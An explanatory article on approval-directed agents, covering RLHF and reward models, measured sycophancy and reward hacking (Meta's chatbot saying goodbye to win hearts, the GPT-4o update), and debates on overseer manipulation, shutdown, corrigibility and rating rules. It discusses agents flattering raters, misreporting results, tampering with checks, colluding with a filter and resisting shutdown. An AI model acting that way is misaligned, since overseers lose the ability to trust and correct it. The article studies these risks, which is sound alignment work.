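# Approval-directed agents: making an idealized overseer's approval the goal of an AI system

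## The worry about approval-seeking and the proposal to aim at approval

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes, at each step, the action it expects its overseer, a particular person, would rate highest. Approval is the overseer's rating of an action as a thing to do now. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed the design in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*. He wanted an alternative to goal-directed agents, which take the action they expect to bring about the outcomes they value most. Most thinking about the safety of advanced AI at the time assumed goal-directed agents and focused on how to make their goals agreeable to humans.

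One difficulty with his proposal is that an agent can earn high ratings not only by being useful but also by flattering the rater, hiding what went wrong or tampering with the record of the ratings. An agent is approval-seeking if it pursues high ratings for their own sake, including by means the overseer would reject if they understood them. Developers already train AI systems on people's ratings, and the results give some idea of how real this danger is.

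### How ratings train an AI system

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent observes a situation and takes an action, and a reward is a number that scores that action. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is its next reply. For a program that operates a computer, an action might be a single click. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. An episode is one complete run of a task and may contain one action or thousands.

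Training changes the policy so as to raise the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write it out, the policy should choose the action with the highest expected value of

r(now) + γ · r(next step) + γ² · r(the step after) + … up to the end of the episode,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action therefore gets credit for whatever follows it. A move that earns nothing by itself can become a habit because it sets up a reward ten steps later.

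The rules of chess can supply the reward for a system learning the game, but no rule determines whether a reply to a worried user was good, so developers ask people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a typical post-training sequence. Developers start with a network that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal replies. They then have it write replies to a prompt, score them, and adjust the network to make high-scoring replies more likely.

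People cannot score every reply in a long training run, and developers usually train a second network, a reward model, to predict their judgements. The data are often comparisons, in which a rater sees two replies and picks one. The reward model learns to give each reply a score r such that

P(rater prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means the rater picks A about 73% of the time. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

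### Why the policy may come to please the rater

In RLHF, the reward is based on a rater's opinion of a reply, so whether the reply helped anyone affects the reward only as far as the rater noticed and cared. Farquhar and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean behaviour that gets high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. They count sycophancy, which is telling users what they would like to hear, as a case in which human ratings are the wrong reward.

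Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the habit worse. They model training as a reweighting, in which the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r), with β standing for how hard the training pushes. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, let p be the share of replies that agree with it, and let Δ be the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. For gentle training the share of agreeing replies then changes by about

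β · p · (1 − p) · Δ.

With β = 1 and Δ = 0.4, a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 60% of the time. One that agreed 2% of the time would stay under 3%, so the effect is small for a model that already corrects the user almost every time. The sign of Δ determines whether agreement rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each test prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average, so Δ was positive. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement with the user's error on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where Δ was negative.

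*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured case from a working product, Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and they do this for about one message in a thousand. The Meta team trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it, at different weights, to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned live users to the resulting chatbots, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions.

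The model learned to say goodbye because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training turned this harmless correlation into a way to get hearts, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn while the user typed gibberish. A version with a third of the weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, but its helpfulness fell by 4%.

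Trickery may not explain the whole 28% increase in hearts. The model's tone also became warmer, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth may be part of what people came for. The helpfulness score also comes from a reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, so the experiment compares one group's approval with another's. The reward model for hearts predicted approval accurately, but that approval was a passing tap on a screen. Across ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained directly for hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real changes in how often users gave hearts.

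In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update partly because users in the trial liked the model. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

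Flattery has sources other than ratings, and two analyses from 2026 suggest that ratings may not be the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or did not change it in the other five.

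In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined human judgements in three collections of comparisons between replies. Raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and much of this agreement was with users who were right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people voting on an open website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries to study differences in values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

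These findings fit the formula better than they fit the slogan that human feedback teaches flattery. Training on ratings strengthens or weakens a habit, depending on which replies the raters favour, but the habit itself may come from text and examples that nobody rated. For Christiano's proposal, it therefore matters a good deal who the overseer is and what they have to judge, but a better overseer can only correct a habit that shows up in the ratings.

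Approval-seeking could also take worse forms than flattery. Farquhar and colleagues expect that agents working on long tasks could learn to disguise the parts of their actions that people would dislike, or to tamper with the tools people use to check them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce these early steps because they lead to higher ratings later.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can be an idealized overseer, with more time and help than the real Hugh ever has. In one version, Arthur asks what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. This rating would be much more considered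 than a user's heart on a chat message.

Suppose Hugh wants a table for eight on Friday at a restaurant that has none left. A goal-directed Arthur whose goal is a confirmed table compares actions by how likely they are to produce one. The action most likely to work may be falsely telling the restaurant that a well-known critic is in the party. Hugh could have included honesty in the goal, but he would also have had to anticipate other problems, such as Arthur booking under several names and cancelling later. An approval-directed Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each action on reflection. If Hugh would be ashamed of the lie about the critic, it scores badly even if he never foresaw it, and joining the waiting list or suggesting another restaurant scores better.

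One drawback is that Arthur will also pass over a good plan if Hugh cannot see its merits. The example also works only if Arthur predicts Hugh's considered rating. If he instead predicts how pleased Hugh will be on hearing "the table is booked", the lie again scores well, as does reporting a booking that does not exist.

In 2014, Christiano assumed for the sake of argument that Arthur contained a black box that predicts ratings. He doubted that such an agent could be found by searching blindly among possible programs and keeping those that behaved well, but he later withdrew this doubt. In 2017, he and several colleagues published an early form of RLHF, which used human judgements as a reward, and versions of it are now commonly used to build chatbots. Christiano also made approval-direction one of the ideas behind iterated amplification, in which the overseer and the AI system become more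 capable together. In 2025, Google DeepMind's MONA work returned to far-sighted approval as a way to train agents over several steps. By 2026, the sycophancy studies had begun to separate the effects of ratings on a model from what it had already learned.

### Three meanings of "approval is the goal"

The phrase can describe a rule for choosing actions. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each possible action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. The predictor may have learned from labelled examples only to be accurate, without ever being rewarded for a high rating. Arthur can choose badly if the prediction is wrong, or if it is right but Hugh himself misjudges the action.

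Approval can also be a training signal. Ratings serve as rewards, and each update makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The finished policy does not need to predict anyone's rating. For example, a model of users' heart reactions scored the replies of Meta's chatbot during training, but the finished chatbot replied without using that model. The danger is that training reinforces whatever raised the ratings, which for this chatbot included saying goodbye.

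A learned motive is what the trained agent in fact pursues, including in situations that training never covered. An Arthur that has made a thousand honest bookings under Hugh's eye, and received top marks for them, may have come to pursue Hugh's marks, full tables, or honest dealing. The record of bookings looks the same in each case, and the difference appears when a lie would certainly go unnoticed. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano warns that agents which maximized reported approval in test cases "need not do so in general", and he compares them with human beings, who do not reliably maximize reproductive fitness. Farquhar and colleagues similarly caution that their own method removes a reward for certain behaviour but does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent.

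Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. The figures from Meta concern a training signal, and they don't show whether the model was seeking hearts in any sense or had just picked up a habit of saying goodbye. An argument that Arthur's choice rule would reject a lie applies to a trained network only if the network follows that rule.

A rival approach treats ratings as evidence about what people want instead of as the thing to maximize. An agent built this way would give little weight to a rating it knew it had won by flattery.

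Christiano's answer to approval-seeking is to keep approval as the target and improve the overseer. This looks promising in the hearts example, since few people who thought it over for an hour would give top marks to a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye. But somebody has to define what Hugh would say after long thought, and thinking longer might change what he cares about. Developers also have to build a source of such judgements, when real people can spare only seconds for most of them. Arthur has to predict missing ratings from the ones people gave, and if those were hasty, he may learn to predict Hugh's hasty judgements instead of his considered ones. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be useful without an extremely powerful overseer, and that examples could be enough to define them. He thought the most important open question was whether anyone could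 realistically build an intelligent one without reintroducing goal-directed behaviour internally. Researchers need to test whether a better overseer removes the original worry, or whether the same difficulty returns in defining, building or predicting that overseer.

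## Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating

Arthur's rule is to list the available actions and take the one with the highest predicted rating. About a year after proposing it, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gave the rating a symbol:

V(a) = how good an action Hugh would consider a to be, upon reflection.

Defining reflection is a separate problem, and for now it can mean a few hours of ordinary thought. Arthur is usually unsure of V(a), so he uses its expected value. Suppose he is certain that Hugh would give 0.1 to the lie about the restaurant critic and 0.7 to suggesting another restaurant. He thinks joining the waiting list is equally likely to get 0.8 or 0.4, which averages 0.6. Arthur therefore suggests the other restaurant. The chance of getting a table affects his choice only as far as it would affect Hugh's ratings.

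A goal-directed agent does a similar calculation with a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome instead of each action. Christiano thinks actions are much easier to score than outcomes. A person might have to evaluate a whole future lasting billions of years to score an outcome well, but Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows to score an action well enough to guide him. In Christiano's example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. If Hugh has the same evidence as Arthur and thinks about it for at least as long, Arthur does as well by predicting which box Hugh would choose as by predicting which box holds the diamond. This requires giving Hugh all of Arthur's evidence, which is hard if Arthur has learned things he cannot easily explain.

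### The lesser of two abilities

In chess, Arthur would not play a winning sacrifice if Hugh would consider it a blunder even after long thought. Arthur would also miss a move that Hugh would admire if he failed to predict that Hugh would admire it. A decision has to look good to both of them, so Christiano concludes in *Approval directed agents* that the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

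Hugh might then wonder why he shouldn't play the game himself. One reason is that his ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once while he does something else. The hypothetical Hugh can also have the benefit of hindsight.

Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions. A chess program uses most of its computation to decide which lines of play to examine next, and Hugh could rate those decisions instead of the final move. Given time, even a modest player can judge whether to examine a capture before a quiet retreat. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions each second, and each is the one Hugh would favour after careful thought, the resulting move can be far better than any Hugh could find. Similarly, someone who can multiply only single digits can check every step in the multiplication of two 100-digit numbers.

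Hugh has then approved the steps but not the move itself, which may be too subtle for him to understand. Christiano considers this a feature because it lets the system surpass its overseer. But it works only if good steps produce a good result, as they do in multiplication. Christiano told a critic who had raised other issues that this was his largest concern. He thought that combining approval-directed parts into an approval-directed whole might be more brittle than doing the same with goal-directed parts.

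### Three ways to specify the rating

A programmer still has to tell the machine what V is. Christiano considered three kinds of black box that might make the predictions, starting with the easiest to use.

The first box understands natural language and can assign a probability to any sentence. The programmer writes a question about how Hugh would score an action after a few hours' thought, and Arthur puts it to the box for every available action. To replace Hugh with a wiser overseer, the programmer only has to describe the replacement in words. The box has to share our concepts, including "Hugh", "understood" and "good".

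A box at the other extreme can judge only precise mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The programmer would need to define Hugh and his process of reflection as an algorithm. Christiano had sketched definitions of this kind and was hesitant about them, though he found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall between the two extremes, sharing some of our concepts but not all.

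The third box learns from labelled examples. Someone gives it pairs of inputs and outputs, and it predicts the output for a new input. Arthur uses it to maintain a model of what he will observe and of approval[T](a), the rating of action a at time T. At each step he

1. takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](a),
2. moves the clock forward and records his next observation, and
3. updates the model if Hugh has entered any ratings.

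Hugh may rate any action at any past time, including those Arthur did not take. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high. He later thought that researchers could aim at systems trained almost entirely by adjusting a network's weights, and he considered learning from examples the closest of the three versions to such a system.

### Predicting a rating and earning one

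If Arthur is clever enough, he will eventually learn that approval[T](a) means whatever Hugh later types in. An agent that wanted high ratings might then try to influence what Hugh types. Christiano claimed that Arthur would not try to, and contrasted Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes its total future reward.

Suppose Hugh would normally rate action X at 0.5 and action Y at 0.6, but taking X puts him in a mood that raises all his ratings by 0.2. An agent that maximizes reward would receive 0.7 for taking X and 0.6 for taking Y, so it takes X. Arthur compares how Hugh would rate the two actions in the same mood, and takes Y because its rating is 0.1 higher in either mood. To learn to make this comparison, he needs some ratings of actions he did not take.

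The critic was not satisfied, and asked about an argument so persuasive that reading it would give Hugh alien values and make him approve of everything Arthur had done. Christiano answered by distinguishing four ratings. The numbers here are illustrative.

| | Rating of leaving Hugh alone | Rating of manipulating Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| From Hugh as he is | 0.8 | 0 |
| From Hugh after manipulation | 0 | 1 |

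An agent that maximizes its next reward manipulates Hugh, because a manipulated Hugh would approve of the manipulation and give it 1, while an unchanged Hugh would give it 0.8 for leaving him alone. Arthur instead starts from his probability p that someone will have manipulated Hugh by the time Hugh enters the rating. The expected rating is 0.8 · (1 − p) for leaving Hugh alone and p for manipulating him, so Arthur manipulates him only if p is above about 44%.

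But p depends on what Arthur is going to do. If he expects to manipulate Hugh, p is high and he manipulates him, while if he expects to leave Hugh alone, p is low and he leaves him alone. Christiano accepted that such a belief could be self-fulfilling, and said that the lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine which belief Arthur ends up with. His original claim was therefore too strong. Unlike a reward maximizer, Arthur doesn't always have a reason to manipulate Hugh, but expecting to do so can give him one, and so could an outsider who took over Hugh's keyboard.

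Christiano put more weight on two other protections. One is to define the rating as what Hugh would say if the action had not happened. The other is to keep actions so small that no single one contains a whole plan for seizing control. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice points out that the second protection depends on what counts as one action, since Christiano sometimes treats even "help me stay in control" as a single action.

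### The claimed advantages

Christiano argued that approval-direction avoids locking in philosophical mistakes. A goal-directed agent needs a decision theory (a rule for choosing actions based on its beliefs and goals) and a prior (its beliefs before seeing any evidence). If either is wrong, the agent may never correct it, because it judges every proposed correction by the faulty standard. Suppose a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit in exchange for Hugh's savings. An agent that multiplies the size of the benefit by its probability might pay, since a large enough benefit can outweigh any small probability. Arthur instead predicts what Hugh would think of handing over the money, and Hugh can object without a theory of how to treat tiny probabilities.

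Arthur still needs some prior to predict Hugh. Christiano accepts that the search for high-rated actions may rely on one implicitly, but says Arthur would not try to preserve it. When designing a successor, for instance, Arthur would use whatever prior Hugh would approve of. This helps with a mistake in Arthur's prior if Hugh could recognize the mistake and it does not also distort Arthur's predictions about Hugh.

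Christiano also claims that the design fails gracefully. If Hugh were so apathetic that he evaluated proposed actions only superficially, Arthur would do his work poorly. Someone would soon notice, he writes, unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed the problem. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, might pursue it aggressively and hide the problem from its users.

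The exception is more common than the word "deliberately" suggests. An apathetic Hugh who reads only the first line of each report will give high marks to "the table is booked" without deciding to approve of concealment. A careless rating probably does little harm when Arthur chooses among five ordinary actions, but if he searches through millions, the one he picks is more likely to have a badly wrong rating. The claim of graceful failure is therefore more convincing for an agent with modest abilities than for a very capable one.

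Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility. He borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, in which an AI considers disassembling its user's brain to extract information and improve its model of the user. A goal-directed agent that is uncertain about its user's values might see a reason to do this. An approval-directed agent only needs to predict that the user would hate the idea to avoid doing it. The user could in principle approve, but only after concluding that the AI's confidence was justified and the case was urgent enough.

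Shutdown works the same way. Suppose Hugh firmly tells Arthur to turn off, but Arthur believes he could serve Hugh better by staying on. Arthur still shuts down if Hugh would rate obedience more highly. Christiano allows that the user might make exceptions for extreme cases where the AI has good information.

This is a weaker guarantee than an off switch. People may want to shut Arthur down because he has begun to misjudge what Hugh wants, and he would then use the same faulty predictions to judge whether Hugh approves of his staying on. As a partial remedy, Christiano suggested that Hugh reward Arthur for sometimes consulting him in high-stakes situations even when Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur would then also ask when he wrongly believed he knew it. Christiano still felt that he had not fully explained how a reasoner can recognize that its own reasoning may be flawed, and wrote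 that approval-direction "just defers the problem to the human overseer".

The last claim is that Arthur inherits his stability from Hugh. An agent that wants X generally wants to go on wanting X, so it tends to keep that goal as it improves itself. Arthur, by contrast, will change how he reasons, or even who oversees him, if Hugh would approve of the change. Christiano expected Hugh's values to stay the same as Hugh became wiser and better informed. A simple overseer could approve a slightly stronger one, and so on, as long as each could recognize a real improvement.

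But a single bad approval could undo this. A reader of the proposal worried that a manipulator could persuade Hugh to hand over his role, which may be much easier than influencing every decision Hugh makes. Arthur would then defer to the manipulator as readily as he had to Hugh. Hugh's ability to change his mind protects him against lock-in, but it also exposes him to this danger.

### The dispute over robustness

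Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate what a user would do and systems that learn what a user wants done in the short term. He called them all act-based agents and argued that they tolerate mistakes well. An AI needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He compared the right interpretation of human preferences to the bottom of a large crater. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will do things like asking the user and avoiding manipulation, which will eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

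Yudkowsky objected, in Christiano's summary, that a system that learns to predict people might model them as approving of actions that maximize expected utility. It would have to fill in details such as what counts as utility and which prior and decision theory to use, and its versions would differ from ours. It might then kill its users because that was the best action by the standard it had attributed to them.

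Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a human would say. He thought the dispute was about how hard it would be for a machine to detect that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain, and whether the problem seems obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans. He still considered it fairly easy to predict that people don't generally endorse actions that kill them.

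They then argued about an AI that normally checks with a person before it acts. Christiano proposed modifying it to consult the person only occasionally, predict the response the rest of the time, and act as if it had received that response. He claimed that if the person behaved sensibly, the modified system would fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed too or if the modified system made an obviously and badly wrong prediction.

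Yudkowsky (2015) answered with an example in which a person can look into ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The error astonishes the person, who can see the balls, but the prediction was reasonable given the AI's data. The barrels stand for features of human values that can't be inferred from one another, so the AI can learn little about the tenth from nine correct answers.

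He also worried that small errors could add up. If a person would raise an important objection in one round out of a hundred, the best single guess for any given round is that they won't raise it. Over a hundred independent rounds, a real person would have about a 63% chance of raising the objection at least once, but it would never come up in a system that always acted on the most likely response. Christiano had already suggested a measure that would help, training a classifier to flag any instruction with even a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection.

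Earlier in the exchange, Yudkowsky had said that a powerful search might find a proposal that would kill Hugh but that he would approve by mistake. Christiano's point about comically bad predictions does not answer this objection, because Arthur's prediction would be correct and the mistake would be Hugh's. Meta's chatbot, which collected hearts by saying goodbye, showed a mild version of the problem. But users give hearts in a moment, and Christiano's argument concerned ratings given after real thought.

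Christiano regarded the difficulty of learning what people would reject as an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that experiments might not settle it in time. A simple system could appear to learn the concept perfectly because the test problems resembled those used in training, and the first real test might come when the system was already powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

### From a choice rule to a training scheme

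In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the rule into a procedure that he said programmers could write immediately. The procedure assumes a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning and treats each decision as a separate episode. The learner is scored only on the action it has just proposed, not on how that action affects later scores. MONA is a later form of this idea, which Filan (2025) describes as optimizing actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

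The procedure uses two learners. A proposes actions, and B can challenge them.

1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system carries it out and moves on.
2. Otherwise, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not, the system carries out the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, a human operator examines the proposal, with help from other approval-directed agents.
4. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
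5. The system discards the proposal and asks A for a new one.

If B expects the operator to uphold a challenge with probability q, challenging is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so B should challenge when q is above one half. In 10,000 decisions, B would see about 100 proposals. If it challenged five, the operator would have to judge only those and could spend days on each.

This design has neither Arthur's explicit list of actions nor his predictor of ratings. Training pushes A towards proposals that would score well if the operator reviewed them, but A learns only from the few that the operator does review. The system never carries out a proposal that the operator has scored, so A cannot raise the score through the effects of the proposed action. A could still raise the score by writing a proposal that misleads the operator.

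The learners need actual scores, so a real operator has to do the thinking in place of the idealized overseer. Christiano expected this to mean something like a week of work with AI assistants. This replaces the problem of defining what Hugh would say on reflection with the problem of whether a week is enough. Because 99% of actions go straight through, the method trains A rather than filtering its actions. A dangerous proposal will probably go ahead unless A has learned from earlier scores not to make it.

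Christiano set a demanding standard for success. If developers can automate a task, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it with not much more resources, and in a way the operator is happy with. For example, an AI that could design a rocket to serve some goal of its own should be able to design one for the operator without unwelcome side effects. For this to work, the AI has to explain its proposals nearly as well as it chooses them. This is hard for a program that flies a drone, which is much easier to train on how well it flies than on its reasons for each movement of the controls. The operator, with assistants, must also be able to tell good explanations from bad ones.

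Christiano also needed to rule out proposals that were useless or harmful but immune to criticism. To block these, an earlier version of the scheme used a slightly less intelligent program to filter everything A and B produced before the operator saw it. He dropped the filter after realizing that A and B might find ways to communicate with it, and warned that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

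## How the overseer should rate actions

Christiano's basic advice in *Approval directed agents* is that Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. If Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, any numbers in the right order would do. But Arthur is usually unsure and averages over the ratings Hugh might give, so the distances between the numbers also affect what Arthur does. If Hugh uses the rating scale badly, Arthur can take a risk that Hugh would hate, even when Arthur predicts the ratings as well as his evidence allows.

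### The bridge

Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Arthur therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives across. Hugh may think a collapse is thousands of times worse than a delay, but his ratings don't reflect this, so Arthur would cross at any risk below 50%.

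Now suppose Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to staying and −100 to a crossing that ends in a collapse. These numbers are only illustrative. Arthur's expected rating for crossing is

0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−100) = −0.01,

so he stays. He would cross only if the risk were below about one in a thousand. Hugh's values and Arthur's beliefs are the same in both cases, and only the rule for turning values into ratings has changed.

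Christiano suggested two remedies. First, Hugh could give the rating of 1 to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. He would then mark Arthur down for crossing even a sound bridge, unless Arthur knew it was sound. Second, Hugh could rate by the stakes, giving a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for too much caution. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both.

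Under the first remedy, Hugh weighs the risk himself, so he has to work out what Arthur knew and which possibilities he was considering. If Hugh instead rates by the stakes, Arthur weighs the risk, but Hugh has to get the proportions right. On Christiano's scale from 0 to 1, the ratings might be 0 for a collapse, about 0.999 for staying and 1 for a safe crossing. If Hugh rates in tenths and gives staying 0.9, Arthur again expects 0.99 for crossing and drives onto the bridge.

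### Whether to answer or say "I don't know"

Language models face a similar choice when they are unsure of a fact. Answering is like crossing the bridge, and saying "I don't know" is like staying. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If t is 0.9, an error loses 9 points. For a model that is exactly 90% sure, the expected score from answering is then 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 9 = 0, the same as from saying "I don't know".

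In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rating rule matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. "I don't know" earned −1 in one version and 0 in the other. The results below are averages over four sets of factual questions, which the model answered without consulting documents.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
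|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Changing one number in the rule cut wrong answers by two thirds and lowered correct answers by about six percentage points. However, the choice of 0 also set how sure the model had to be before answering was worthwhile. *TIAR* (2026) points out that with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, this threshold is 50%, which would be reckless for a question about a drug dose. Fixed rewards like these can also make models too cautious. *KARL* (2026) describes models that collapse into abstaining. The training method learns from differences between several replies to the same question, so it has nothing to learn from once every reply is "I don't know".

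Wei and colleagues also explored a rule that resembles Christiano's first remedy. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge. For those questions, they scored "I don't know" as +1 and any other reply as −1.

Telling a model a rule has much less effect than training it on the rule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models how many points they would lose for an error, from 0.1 to 100, and let them answer or abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. Ten models from 2025 would all have done better on those questions if a simple program had compared their stated confidence with the penalty and decided for them whether to answer. Stated confidence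 may differ from whatever inside a model determines its choice, but Hugh still can't assume that a real agent will do Arthur's arithmetic just because someone has explained the ratings to it.

### Two ways to calculate an expected value

When Hugh doesn't know how an action will turn out, as will often happen, the natural way to rate it by the stakes is to use its expected value. Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate this. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities someone would assign after learning that the agent had taken the action, so an action can score well because it is a sign of something good that it didn't cause. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would cause. The two theories usually give the same answer. For example, Arthur's decision to drive onto the bridge isn't evidence about the state of its cables, so crossing has the same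 expected value under both.

They disagree on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Arthur can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already predicted his choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that he would take that box alone.

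According to EDT, Arthur should take one box, because that is worth 0.99 · $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 · $1,000 + 0.01 · $1,001,000 = $11,000. According to CDT, he should take both, because his choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If q is the probability that it holds the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 · q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

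### Oesterheld's model

If Arthur and Hugh hold different decision theories, it is not obvious which of them will determine what Arthur does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked this out for a single decision. His model has five parts:

- A is the agent's action.
- H is the history of the world, including the past that influenced the agent and the future that the action influences.
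- O is what the overseer observes of H before giving the rating.
- E is extra information that only the overseer has about how to calculate the rating.
- R is the rating.

The overseer also knows everything the agent knows, a demanding condition that comes up again with AI-assisted overseers. A utility function U represents how good the designer considers each possible history to be, and the rating is the overseer's estimate of U(H). The overseer therefore can't rate an action for its own sake. Hugh could still mark down the lie about the restaurant critic, but only for its effects on the world.

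Using 𝔼 for an expected value and small letters for particular values of A, O and E, an evidential overseer gives the rating

𝔼[U(H) | e, a, o],

while a causal overseer gives

𝔼[U(H) | e, do(a), o].

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside, so the action carries no information about what would normally have led to it. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected rating, which is 𝔼[R | a] if the agent uses EDT and 𝔼[R | do(a)] if it uses CDT.

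Once Arthur has taken both boxes, even a causal Hugh agrees that the opaque box is probably empty. The evidential formula therefore gives the most accurate estimate of what Arthur has achieved, but rewarding Arthur by it can teach him to choose in a way Hugh thinks is wrong. Hugh has to decide whether the rating should be an accurate report or a good incentive. Oesterheld suggests that the incentive arguably matters more, but he allows that a believer in CDT might prefer the accurate report. In his results, "causal overseer" simply means one who rates by the formula with do(a).

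### Whose decision theory governs

The answer depends on what the overseer sees before rating. Oesterheld considers two extremes.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, Hugh sees how much money Arthur has made. More generally, his observation is so informative that the action adds nothing to his estimate:

𝔼[U(H) | e, a, o] = 𝔼[U(H) | e, do(a), o] = 𝔼[U(H) | e, o].

Arthur's own decision theory then governs his behaviour.

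In the other version, someone secretly invests the money in things Hugh values, and Hugh sees only which boxes Arthur took. His observation of the world adds nothing to what the action tells him:

𝔼[U(H) | e, a, o] = 𝔼[U(H) | e, a] and 𝔼[U(H) | e, do(a), o] = 𝔼[U(H) | e, do(a)].

Hugh's decision theory then governs Arthur's behaviour. The eight cases come out as follows.

| Arthur uses | Hugh uses | Hugh sees the money | Hugh sees only the choice |
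|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

Suppose one point of rating stands for one dollar. If Hugh sees the money, he has nothing to estimate and gives Arthur 1,000,000 points for a million dollars. An evidential Arthur expects 990,000 points for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. A causal Arthur thinks the contents are already fixed, so he expects 1,000 points more for taking both. Hugh's decision theory doesn't affect either calculation.

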